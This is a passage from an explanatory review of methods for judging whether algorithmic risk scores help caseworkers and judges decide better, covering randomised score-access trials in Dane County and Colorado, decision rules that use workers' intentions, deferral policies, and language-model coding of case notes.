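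Even so, the data can sometimes prove that the current rule is off the frontier. We can test this by assuming that the rule was right in every case where the outcome is missing, which is the assumption most favorable to it. If another rule still performs better, then it performs better regardless of what the missing outcomes were.

Suppose the current rule is to investigate every call of a certain kind, but workers did not always follow it and left 70 of 100 such calls alone. Of those 70 children, 10 came to harm and 60 did not, so the rule was wrong about at least 60. A rule that left all 100 alone would be wrong about at most 40: the 10 who came to harm and the 30 whose outcomes without investigation are unknown. It would therefore be more accurate, however well the workers chose those 30. If workers had left only 50 alone and 5 had come to harm, the current rule would be wrong about at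 least 45 and the alternative about anywhere from 5 to 55, so the data could not show which was more accurate.

The paper proves that whenever the current rule fails this test, a single alternative rule improves accuracy for both groups under every possible set of missing outcomes, without widening the fairness gap. Passing the test shows only that the current rule could be on the frontier.

The result has several limits. It gives equal weight to an unnecessary visit and a missed child who is later harmed, which few agencies would accept. It also requires that workers sometimes left each kind of case alone, and that harm followed in some of those cases but not others, so it cannot cover referrals that the law requires the county to investigate. In the October 2026 draft, the statistical tests cover only the setting without soft information, and the method for the setting with it is still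 in progress. Both the current rule and its rivals decide from the records alone, so the test can show that a better formula exists but not whether any formula would do better than the person who heard the call.

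## Randomising who sees the score

When calls reach workers by rota, what an analyst can learn depends on how those workers happen to differ. An agency with a scoring tool can create its own comparison by randomising, for each call, whether the screener sees the score. The screener still makes every decision and can use whatever the caller says.

### Why the workers' hidden knowledge does not matter here

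As before, A is 1 if the screener sees the score and 0 if not, and D₁ and D₀ are the decisions she would make with and without it. Then

E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(D₁) | A = 1] = E[Y(D₁)]

E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(D₀) | A = 0] = E[Y(D₀)].

In each line, the first step replaces the recorded outcome with the outcome of the decision the screener made. The second step holds because the coin is independent of everything about the call, so each group is a random sample of all families. Subtracting one line from the other gives E[Y(D₁) − Y(D₀)], the effect of showing the score. Both decisions can depend on U in any way, because the proof requires only A, not D, to be independent of the potential outcomes.

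The notation relies on the exclusion assumption. If investigators also saw the score, the difference between the groups would still measure the effect of access, but some of that effect would come from how investigators used the score.

Randomising who sees the score leaves the agency's other questions open. Comparing investigated with uninvestigated families is still just as misleading. The trial also gives no direct estimate of what the algorithm would achieve alone, because the algorithm did not make the decisions for any group.

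An analyst could estimate the effect of investigating by using the coin as an instrument. In the thousand calls, showing the score raised investigations from 24% to 28% and lowered harm from 9.2% to 8.0%. Dividing the change in harm by the change in investigations gives −30 percentage points. This is the right effect for the 40 extra families, all of whom had danger signs, but only because the score never led a screener to drop a family she would otherwise have visited. If screeners swap some families for others, the number of visits may barely change, and the division then gives a huge or meaningless figure.

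### One judge in Dane County

Researchers ran such a trial in Dane County with its pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which recommends release or cash bail. In a random half of the hearings, the judge received the tool's ratings and recommendation. In the other half, only the researchers knew what the tool would have recommended. Imai and colleagues analysed the trial first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of the data, with 1,891 cases. All of them are first arrests, which makes it less likely that a score shown in one case influenced another.

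The preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts behind these percentages:

| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge required bail, tool advised release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge released, tool advised bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge required bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often (standard error 2.0) after seeing its advice, but required bail at almost the same rate.

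Imai and colleagues wanted to know whether the tool made the judge strict with the right people, so they classified defendants by what each would do under either decision. A preventable case is someone who would miss court or commit a new crime only if released. A risky case would do so whatever the judge decided, and a safe case would not do so under either decision. The classification assumes that a strict decision never causes the bad outcome. Applied to the thousand calls, it gives:

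| | All calls | Investigated without the score | Investigated with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventable | 60 | 48 | 60 |
| Risky | 80 | 36 | 44 |
| Safe | 860 | 156 | 176 |

A trial can recover the change in each row. A preventable case ends in harm only if nobody visits, so 12 fewer harmed children with the score means that screeners visited 12 more preventable cases. Only risky cases end in harm after a visit, and there were 44 of these with the score and 36 without it, so screeners visited 8 more risky cases. Among the families that screeners did not visit, 684 had no harm with the score, down from 704 without it, so screeners visited 20 more safe families.

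The trial can't recover the size of each class, which depends on the averages of Y(0) and Y(1). Without those averages, the county could not tell whether 12 more preventable cases were a fifth of the total or a fiftieth. It would have to assume unconfoundedness, which Imai and colleagues doubted in their own data, or settle for bounds.

Imai and colleagues found that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They also found tentative signs that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men.

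### Was the judge better than the tool?

Ben-Michael and colleagues use a simpler measure based only on Y(0), the outcome after release. Releasing someone who then misbehaves is a false negative, and requiring bail from someone who would have behaved is a false positive. The records show the false negatives but not the false positives, because of the selective labels problem.

The difference in false positives between the two groups can still be worked out. In each group, the people who would have behaved if released are either true negatives, whom the judge released, or false positives. The coin makes their share the same in both groups, so if one group has more true negatives, it has that many fewer false positives:

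FP₁ − FP₀ = TN₀ − TN₁.

In the thousand calls, showing the score cut false negatives from 56 to 36 and true negatives from 704 to 684, so false positives rose by 20. Twelve fewer children came to harm, but the total number of errors did not change. Half of the calls with danger signs would end without harm anyway, so the 40 extra visits to such families count as 20 correct decisions and 20 mistakes. Whether this is an improvement depends at least as much on how the two kinds of error are weighted as on the statistics. A county that thought an unneeded visit half as bad as a missed child would see an improvement.

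In Dane County, the recommendation made no significant difference to the judge's errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The analysis covers about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method.

They could only bound the difference in error rates between the judge and the tool deciding alone. As in the comparison of doctors with an enrolment rule, cases where both made the same decision cancel out. Where the judge released someone for whom the tool advised bail, the record shows which of them was right. It doesn't show this where the judge required bail from someone the tool would have released, which happened in 9.4% of hearings in one group and 7.4% in the other. Each of these cases could favour the judge or the tool, so the range for the difference is at most about 15 points wide (twice 7.4).

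The tool alone would have required bail needlessly more often than the judge did, and its total error rate for violent crime was higher. The judge's decisions were preferable for anyone who thinks needless bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent crime. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below these thresholds, the data could not show whether the judge's or the tool's decisions were better.

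This does not show that the judge had information that the tool lacked. The tool recommended bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%, while only 5% of defendants were later involved in a violent crime. Measured by violent crime, most recommendations of bail count as errors, and any stricter rule would look worse. A comparison at equal bail rates, like the one Angelova and colleagues made, would be more informative about whether the judge had such information.

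Researchers can use the same data to test rules that were not part of the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes, though much stronger models are now available.

### A hotline trial in Colorado

The trial in *Better Together?* took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomised access to the score by household, and each child kept the same status if someone reported the family again. Their analysis includes 4,681 children. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

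The researchers used statewide hospital records to avoid relying on the agency's own files. They counted visits starting 30 days after the report, since an investigator may send a child to a doctor. They combined six kinds of hospital visit, such as emergencies and injuries, into a harm index measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
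| Harm index | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.88 points (−60%) | 0.004 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis per child | 0.012 | −0.002 (−16%) | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, and the result held up in most of the researchers' checks. The software failed to display a score for 11% of the children in the group with access, and these children did no better than the control group, as one would expect if the score was what mattered. However, the researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the index that combines them or the comparison of the worst 1%. When they counted distinct hospital visits, the p-value was 0.100. The trial is fair evidence that the score reduced harm, but a second trial could easily find a much smaller effect.

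Teams investigated about 30% of cases whether or not they could see the score. In both groups, the rate of investigation was nearly the same at every score. An earlier draft had reported that teams with access were slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but the researchers traced this result to 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool.

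Access to the score changed which families the teams chose to investigate. Among children the teams did not investigate, the later harm index was 0.060 lower with the score (standard error 0.033). The agency did nothing for these children at that point, so the difference comes from which children were in the group. Among investigated children, investigators found injuries in about 11% of cases with the score and 6% without it. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams with the score also favoured those who had recently been in hospital, even though the teams could not see medical records.

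Since the scores did not predict the teams' choices, the improvement must have come from something else the workers noticed. In their notes, teams with the score were about four percentage points more likely to mention custody or the other children in the household, and similarly more likely to discuss what was new or urgent. The reduction in harm occurred almost entirely in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes or had a long discussion. The researchers suggest that a ready summary of the family's history left the workers more time to think about the call.

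If the score worked only by changing who was investigated, the figures imply that the investigations were very effective. The two groups were in equal danger at the start. If the 70% of children left alone were safer by 0.06 than those left alone in the control group, the 30% investigated must have been in greater danger than their counterparts, by about 0.14. Yet they ended up no worse off than the investigated children in the control group, so the investigations must have removed all of that extra danger. This is possible, but the margins of error are wide, and part of the apparent benefit may be luck.

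The trial also shows why random assignment to see the score often fails as an instrument for investigation. Seeing the score changed which families teams investigated but not how many, so the instrumental-variables estimate would require dividing by zero.

### Estimating what the algorithm would have done

The law did not allow the researchers to let the algorithm decide, so they estimated its performance from the control group. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams. They then assigned each child an outcome:

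- If the team and the algorithm agreed, they used the recorded outcome.
- If the team investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit.
- If the algorithm would have investigated and the team did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit, R, from the recorded harm, stopping at the level of a child with no hospital visits. R was the same for every child, and they repeated the calculation for many values of R.

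When R was below one standard deviation, the teams with the score did better than this imagined algorithm, though the difference was not statistically significant. For larger values, the two did about equally well. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, since children who entered foster care differed from other children by only about half that much.

The second assumption is that visits achieved nothing for children with lower scores whom a team investigated anyway. Unrecorded information matters here because teams often investigated these children on the basis of what the caller said. The assumption treats that extra knowledge as worthless, which favours the algorithm, so the comparison does not need unconfoundedness for these children. It does require that visits never do harm, because an algorithm that avoided harmful visits would do better than this supposed best case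 for the algorithm.

Assuming a single value of R is cruder. Teams had good reason to leave some high-scoring children alone, since 30% of those with the top score had been investigated in the previous year and another investigation might have added little. Assuming the same benefit for every child would then again make the algorithm look better than it is. But if teams missed the children whom a visit would have helped most, R should be larger for them. Trying many values of R accounts for this only roughly.

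*Better Together?* concludes that people who see the score would outperform the algorithm. The evidence supports the weaker claim that they did about as well as an algorithm that had been given several advantages.

The researchers also asked whether the county should investigate every child with a score of 20. In the control group, where teams could not see the score, the children with that score whom teams did not investigate later had a harm index almost 0.6 above average. Where teams could see the score, the figure was 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference). A compulsory rule might have helped teams who could not see the score, but it would have added little for those who could.

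### Advice that changed few decisions

Liu and colleagues mention a pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested job programmes. It took place in Swiss employment offices. Stefanie Behncke and colleagues, who published the results in 2009, randomised access to the tool by caseworker instead of by case. The trial can't show whether the suggested programmes would have worked better, because too few clients entered them on the tool's advice.

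An experiment in college admissions varied the score itself. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, trained two models on slightly different sets of past applications to a highly selective American university. The models, which scored applicants from 1 to 10, were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. For each applicant, a random draw determined which model's score the admissions officers saw.

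Applicants with the same records could therefore have different scores by chance, which provides the overlap that a single model's scores lack. The researchers also never had to show anybody a score they knew was wrong.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33, p = 0.21). Admission rates still rose steadily with the displayed score, mostly because strong applications got high scores and would have impressed the officers anyway.

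Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. But about 4% of these applicants were admitted, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the higher score could have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment also has no group without a score, so it measures the effect of seeing one score rather than another, not the effect of having a score at all. In Colorado, access to a score seems to have improved teams' choice of families even though they did not follow the number.

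### What can spoil the comparison

Workers who see scores for half their cases may learn from them, and the control group would then no longer represent the agency as it was before the tool. Suppose that, after some months, the screeners in the thousand-call example recognise 180 of the 200 danger signs even when no score appears. Cases of harm in the control group fall from 92 to 86, and the trial's estimate is that the score prevents 6 cases when it actually prevents 12.

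Competition for investigators has the opposite effect. If the 40 extra visits to families with scores replace visits to families without them, cases of harm in the control group rise from 92 to about 100, and the score appears to prevent 20 cases.

The Colorado researchers looked for both problems. Families without scores fared no worse on days when more of the other families had scores. The benefit was about the same across the first three quarters of the sample and disappeared in the last. That could be a sign of learning, but it could equally be because hospital visits by those children were tracked for only a short time. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out either problem. Randomising by caseworker, as in Switzerland, stops caseworkers from applying what they learn from scored cases to unscored ones, although they can still pass it on to colleagues. It also leaves far fewer units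 to compare, because an agency has many more calls than screeners.

Problems in running a trial can also affect its results. The Colorado researchers randomised 6,852 children but analysed 4,681. The children they left out included those with a sibling already in the trial and 238 whose assignments were overwritten by a software error. The two remaining groups were similar on everything the researchers checked, including earlier hospital visits.

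Serious harm to children is rare, so changes in it are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harm from 9.2% to 8.0%, at the usual 5% significance level, a county would need about 8,600 calls in each group. At the rate of optional referrals that Allegheny County received in 2017, that would take about a year and a half. If harm were a tenth as common and the score reduced it by the same proportion, the county would need about 93,000 calls in each group, which would take about 16 years. The Colorado trial was far too small to detect a plausible change in removals from home. Researchers therefore combine outcomes into an index or use more common events such as injuries, but they then have to argue that those events reflect maltreatment.

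A result from one agency may not hold in another. The Dane County trial observed a single judge. The Colorado county investigates about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Its workers decide in groups, using a score that deliberately leaves out the current allegation. Effects can also change over time. Judges in Virginia used risk scores less as the years went by, according to research that Lee and colleagues describe.

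An analyst could try to adjust for such differences by reweighting the trial's cases to match the families in the second agency, but the effect of access also depends on how well the workers there already use what callers tell them. If Allegheny's screeners already caught every danger sign in the thousand calls, the same score would prevent no harm there, and no reweighting on X would reveal this.

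## Recording and using what the caseworker knows

A trial that randomises the score still does not record what callers say. But the screener hears it, and her decision partly reflects it. An agency can record that decision, or some of the reasons behind it, and use this record as data.

### The intended decision as an input

Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, study rules with two inputs: the records X and the decision the worker would make if left alone. Write I = 1 if the screener intends to investigate and I = 0 if she does not. For each combination, the rule picks the decision with the lower expected harm:

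rule(i, x) = the d that minimises E[Y(d) | I = i, X = x].

On average, this rule does at least as well as the best rule based on X alone, because it can still make the same choice for I = 1 and I = 0 when that is best. It also does at least as well as the screener, because it can always do what she intends. If unconfoundedness holds, I adds no useful information beyond X, and the rule is the same as the best rule based on X.

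Suppose the county counts each visit as equivalent to a tenth of a case of harm, so that it has a reason not to visit everybody. It receives the thousand calls with hidden danger signs and another thousand with a 10% risk of harm whether or not anyone visits. Screeners investigate 240 of each kind.

| Who decides | Danger-sign calls | Steady-risk calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 92 + 24 = 116 | 100 + 24 = 124 | 240 |
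| Best rule from X | 140 | 100 | 240 |
| Rule using X and I | 116 | 100 | 216 |

The best rule that uses only the records visits nobody, because a visit to a randomly chosen family prevents at most 0.06 cases of harm, less than the 0.1 needed to justify it. The combined rule follows the screeners on the first kind of call, where their intentions reflect what callers said, and overrides them on the second kind.

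To find this rule, the county has to know how the families that screeners visited would have fared without a visit. Stensrud and colleagues obtain this by subtraction:

E[Y(0) | I = 1, X] = ( E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y | I = 0, X] × P(I = 0 | X) ) / P(I = 1 | X).

For the danger-sign calls, this gives (14% − 5.6%) / 0.24 = 35%. In past records, the intended decision is the one the screener made, so nobody needs to have asked about it. But the 14% has to come from another source, such as an instrument or an experiment that randomised the decision itself. The method therefore uses unrecorded information without restoring unconfoundedness, and it requires the same outside evidence as finding the best rule from X.

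Stensrud and colleagues tried it on resampled data about 13,011 patients whom British hospitals had assessed for intensive care. The instrument was whether intensive-care beds were fuller than usual. Of these patients, 86% survived for seven days. Estimated seven-day survival was 93% under the best rule based on age, sex and a score for organ failure, and 97% under the rule that also used the doctor's decision. The 95% confidence intervals were 40% to 100% and 77% to 100%, respectively, so we cannot conclude from these data that either rule would do better than the doctors.

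Adding bed occupancy as another input raised the estimate to 98%. Doctors may admit nearly everyone when beds are free but only the sickest when beds are scarce, so an admission on a crowded day is stronger evidence that the patient was in danger. On a hotline, a decision to visit a family despite a long queue would likewise be stronger evidence of danger, even though the queue is usually best left out of X.

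In future cases, someone would have to ask the worker what she intends, and the guarantee holds only if her answer matches the decision she would have made before. Stensrud and colleagues warn that intentions may change once people know that an algorithm uses them. If screeners felt less responsible for the final decision and answered "visit" to all thousand danger-sign calls to be safe, a rule based on their answers would send visits to everyone. The cost would be 80 + 100 = 180, which is worse than under either the screeners' old decisions or the rule based on X.

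The problem is greater when decisions repeat. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that people have little reason to state, or even think about, a choice that an algorithm can overrule, and that their answers may become unreliable after it contradicts them repeatedly. They propose leaving decisions to people up to some point in a case, then switching to an algorithm that takes the earlier decisions into account. The best switching point can differ from case to case, and the algorithm can use the person's latest intention at the switch. The best such policy is at least as good as people alone or the algorithm alone. Until the switch, people's intentions are their real decisions, so nobody has to answer hypothetical questions.

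### When the worker can be left out

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) prove in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* that an algorithm can ignore a human's decision without doing worse if that decision depends only on things the algorithm also observes. Otherwise, ignoring the decision may make the algorithm perform worse, even if the human decides badly.

In their simulation, a doctor repeatedly decides whether to give a patient a drug, knowing the patient's hormone level, mood and wealth. She combines these facts wrongly and always picks the much worse option. The algorithm observes only the hormone level. Given that alone, both options have the same average outcome, so the algorithm does no better than chance. When it also receives her decision, it learns to always choose the opposite. The total health reward was about 4,600 for the doctor, 12,100 for random choices, 12,200 for the algorithm alone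 and 19,700 for the algorithm that used her decision.

The simulation shows that a screener's decision is useful as data if it is related to the outcome, whether or not it is correct, although no real hotline has screeners who are reliably wrong. Where the decision is unrelated to the outcome, as on the steady-risk calls, the county would lose nothing by ignoring it.

Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the algorithm could consult the doctor. The reward was about 13,000 with a 10% limit and 15,600 with a 50% limit. A county could use a similar limit to decide which calls deserve a supervisor's time.

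### Dividing cases between people and an algorithm

A rule that uses intended decisions needs a person to consider every case. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use X to decide in advance whether a person or an algorithm handles each case. Their method learns the routing rule and the algorithm's decision rule together from past human decisions, allowing for unobserved confounding up to the factor L of the marginal sensitivity model.

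In their illustration, all patients have the same records. Half would gain 2 units of health if treated and nothing if untreated. The other half would gain 1 unit if untreated and nothing if treated. Doctors can partly tell the two groups apart and choose correctly 80% of the time, for an average gain of 1.2. Treating everyone would give an average gain of 1. But 80% of the patients whom doctors treated belong to the first group, so the average recorded gain among treated patients is 1.6. An analyst who assumed unconfoundedness would therefore replace the doctors' decisions with a rule that treats everyone. With L = 4, the gain from treating everyone could be as low as 1, which is less than the doctors' 1.2, so the method leaves the decisions to the doctors.

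The result depends on L, as it did for bounds. For the danger-sign calls, counting only harm, L = 1.5 gives a worst case of 8.8% harmed if every call is screened out. This is lower than the 9.2% harmed under the screeners' decisions, so the method would assign these calls to the algorithm, and harm would rise to 14%. With L = 2, the worst case is 10.1%, so the calls stay with the screeners.

Gao and Yin prove that, if L is large enough and there are enough data, a division that looks better in the worst case is better. They tested the method on synthetic data, home-equity loans and a stroke trial. In the synthetic test, a cautious algorithm working alone almost never beat the simulated humans, but the combined system beat them when L was near its true value. When L was too small, no method improved on treating nobody. When the workers differed in how much they knew, a version that learned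 which worker to send each case to did better still.

These tests are weak evidence about real caseworkers. In the lending and stroke tests, Gao and Yin generated the human decisions with the same kind of confounding that their method assumes. Another test used five real people's judgements about whether sentences were scientific, but Gao and Yin created the confounding by deleting some of the data. Routing would also save less labour at a hotline than at a lender, because someone has to answer the phone before anybody can route the call.

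### A judgement before the score

Allegheny's screeners already rate risk and safety before they run the tool. An agency could also ask them for a provisional decision at that point. It would then have both the decision without the score, D₀, and the decision with it, D₁, for every call. Stensrud and colleagues note that studying how people use algorithmic advice requires knowing their intentions both before and after they receive it.

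If screeners recorded a provisional decision before seeing the score and a final decision afterward, the agency could see which families the score caused them to add or drop. A trial can show this only on average. The agency would also have a record of what the screener intended before the score could influence them. But asking for the provisional decision may change the final one, since people may be reluctant to contradict what they have just written down. The agency could check this by requesting the provisional decision on a random half of calls and comparing final decisions between the two halves.

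Recording the screeners' first decision does not make their final decision unconfounded. Suppose that, as in the earlier example of showing the score, screeners first decide not to investigate 760 of the thousand calls, then look at the score and decide to investigate the 40 of them with danger signs. Harm follows 20% of the 40 investigated calls and 5% of the other 720. An analyst who adjusted for X and the first decision would conclude that investigations raise harm by 15 percentage points, when they lowered it by 30 points for those 40 families.

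A rating of danger would be more useful than a yes or no, because it can distinguish between calls that led to the same provisional decision. If the rating captured everything from the call that affects both the final decision and harm, adding it to X would restore unconfoundedness. A three-level rating is unlikely to capture that much. And if ratings come to determine which calls a supervisor reviews, or are used to build the next version of the score, screeners have a reason to enter the rating that gets the result they want.

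### Turning notes into variables

Caseworkers' notes contain much more information than databases can use. Language models can now read these notes and fill in fields that nobody had time to code by hand.

Agency databases often reduce drug and alcohol problems to a single yes-or-no flag. In *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification*, Perron, Stoll and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could identify the substances described in reports of child-protection investigations in a Midwestern state. They ran an open model with 20 billion parameters on their own computers, so that no confidential text left the building, and asked it which of seven kinds of substance each report described. A human reviewer then checked 900 reports.

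| Substance | Share of the model's positive labels that were right |
|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100% |
| Opioids | 100% |
| Cannabis | 99% |
| Stimulants | 99% |
| Sedatives | 92% |
| Hallucinogens | 56% |
| Inhalants | 35% |

The failures came from rare categories with ambiguous words. In one report, the model mistook acid used to prepare crack cocaine for LSD. When the researchers processed about 15,000 reports twice, the two runs agreed on 92.1% to 99.1% of labels, depending on the category. However, the model had labelled 700 of the 900 checked reports positive, so the study provides much better evidence about false alarms than about missed problems.

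Perron and colleagues also summarise earlier work in which small models detected substance problems, firearms and opioids almost as reliably as experts, but detected domestic violence less reliably. This exception is discouraging because callers describe domestic violence indirectly and it may matter a great deal to a screener.

Longer files are also harder for language models. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested whether a local model could identify child-welfare case notes relevant to a family's agreed goals, and found somewhat more false positives in cases lasting more than a year. In another field, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that the best models agreed with two experts' coding of interviews 87–93% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (2025)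 found that the models it tested, now outdated, often produced a value when the text contained none. On a hotline, such a model could record that there were no weapons when the caller had not mentioned weapons at all.

Even accurate coding can leave much of the bias. Suppose software reads transcripts of the thousand calls. It finds the danger sign in 180 of the 200 calls that have it, and wrongly reports it in 40 of the other 800. An analyst who adjusts for this field would estimate that 10.2% are harmed with or without investigation, and conclude that investigation makes no difference. This is closer to the true effect, a 6-point fall, than the original estimate of a 7.6-point rise. If the software found the sign in 198 of the 200 calls and made only 8 false reports, the estimate would be a 4.6-point fall.

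Coding can add only information that somebody stated and the agency kept. A transcript would include the caller's words but not necessarily the hesitation in her voice, and a screener's summary would omit whatever she thought unimportant. The reports that Perron and colleagues used describe what investigators found, so they exist only for families the county had already investigated. They could help with research on what happens after an investigation, but they cannot make the screening decision unconfounded, because screened-out families have no such report and screeners had not read one when they made their decisions. Making that decision unconfounded would require text from the call itself, in the same form for every family.

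A further problem is that workers who write notes after deciding may choose details that justify the decision. Case notes can also serve as evidence in court, as *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) mentions, which gives workers another reason to write defensively. Suppose screeners mention danger in their notes on all 240 calls they investigated, including the 80 without danger signs, and on the 40 danger-sign calls they did not investigate. Among calls with danger in the notes, 15% of investigated children and 50% of the others come to harm, so visits seem to lower the risk by 35 points. The true reduction for those 280 calls is 21 points. Screeners investigated none of the remaining 720 calls, so no comparison is possible there. An agency could avoid this problem by recording calls, or by locking the screener's notes before she decides.

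Fuller records also mean more surveillance of families, most of whom have not agreed to it. A transcript preserves false accusations along with true ones, and if the coded fields feed into later scores, a neighbour's false accusation could count against a family for years. Pennsylvania, where Allegheny's tool is used, requires old unfounded reports to be deleted, and recording every call in detail would work against the purpose of that rule.

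An agency could limit the intrusion by using coded text to train and test the score but not to compute live scores, as the two-stage methods for runtime confounding allow. It could also transcribe a random sample of calls, code a few fields and delete the recordings. That would be enough to estimate how much the callers' words confound the comparison, though the coded fields would still be sensitive. Families would lose privacy whether or not the estimates improved.

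### Showing facts instead of a score

Agencies can also help workers combine the records with what they have heard, without collecting more information about families. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies software that picks a few facts from a long file and displays them in place of a prediction or recommendation. Instead of the risk score of 16 she sees now, a screener might see that a court removed an older sibling last year and that the father has just left jail. She can check both facts and judge whether they bear on what the caller said.

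The best choice of facts depends on how the reader interprets omissions. Suppose the software shows three facts and none concerns violence. What Guo and Spiess call a sophisticated reader infers that the file probably contains no serious violence, since the software would have shown it. A naive reader assumes an average chance of violence, as if the software had picked the facts at random. Guo and Spiess prove that a display designed for sophisticated readers can mislead naive ones very badly, and that finding the best display for sophisticated readers can be computationally infeasible. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom the simple method of adding the most informative fact at each step often works well.

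Guo and Spiess tested this with simulated readers and data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis area. When the software could show up to ten facts, choosing them separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 facts. The simulation did not include caseworkers, and in the main model the human has no private information, although Guo and Spiess discuss private information as an extension.

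Experiments suggest that selective display can help, though not always. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained software to predict when extra information, such as a model's prediction, would reduce a person's errors, and to show it only then. In two user studies, participants sometimes did better when the software decided when to show the information than when they decided themselves, but the advantage varied between tasks. People seemed to follow advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it. The participants' decisions could not change the right answers to the tasks, whereas a screener's decision to send someone to visit a child can change the child's outcome.

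Highlighted facts come from X, so highlighting them does not restore unconfoundedness. It may even increase the confounding if it lets screeners pay more attention to the caller. To find out whether highlighting protects children, a county would have to randomise which calls get it, as researchers have done with scores.
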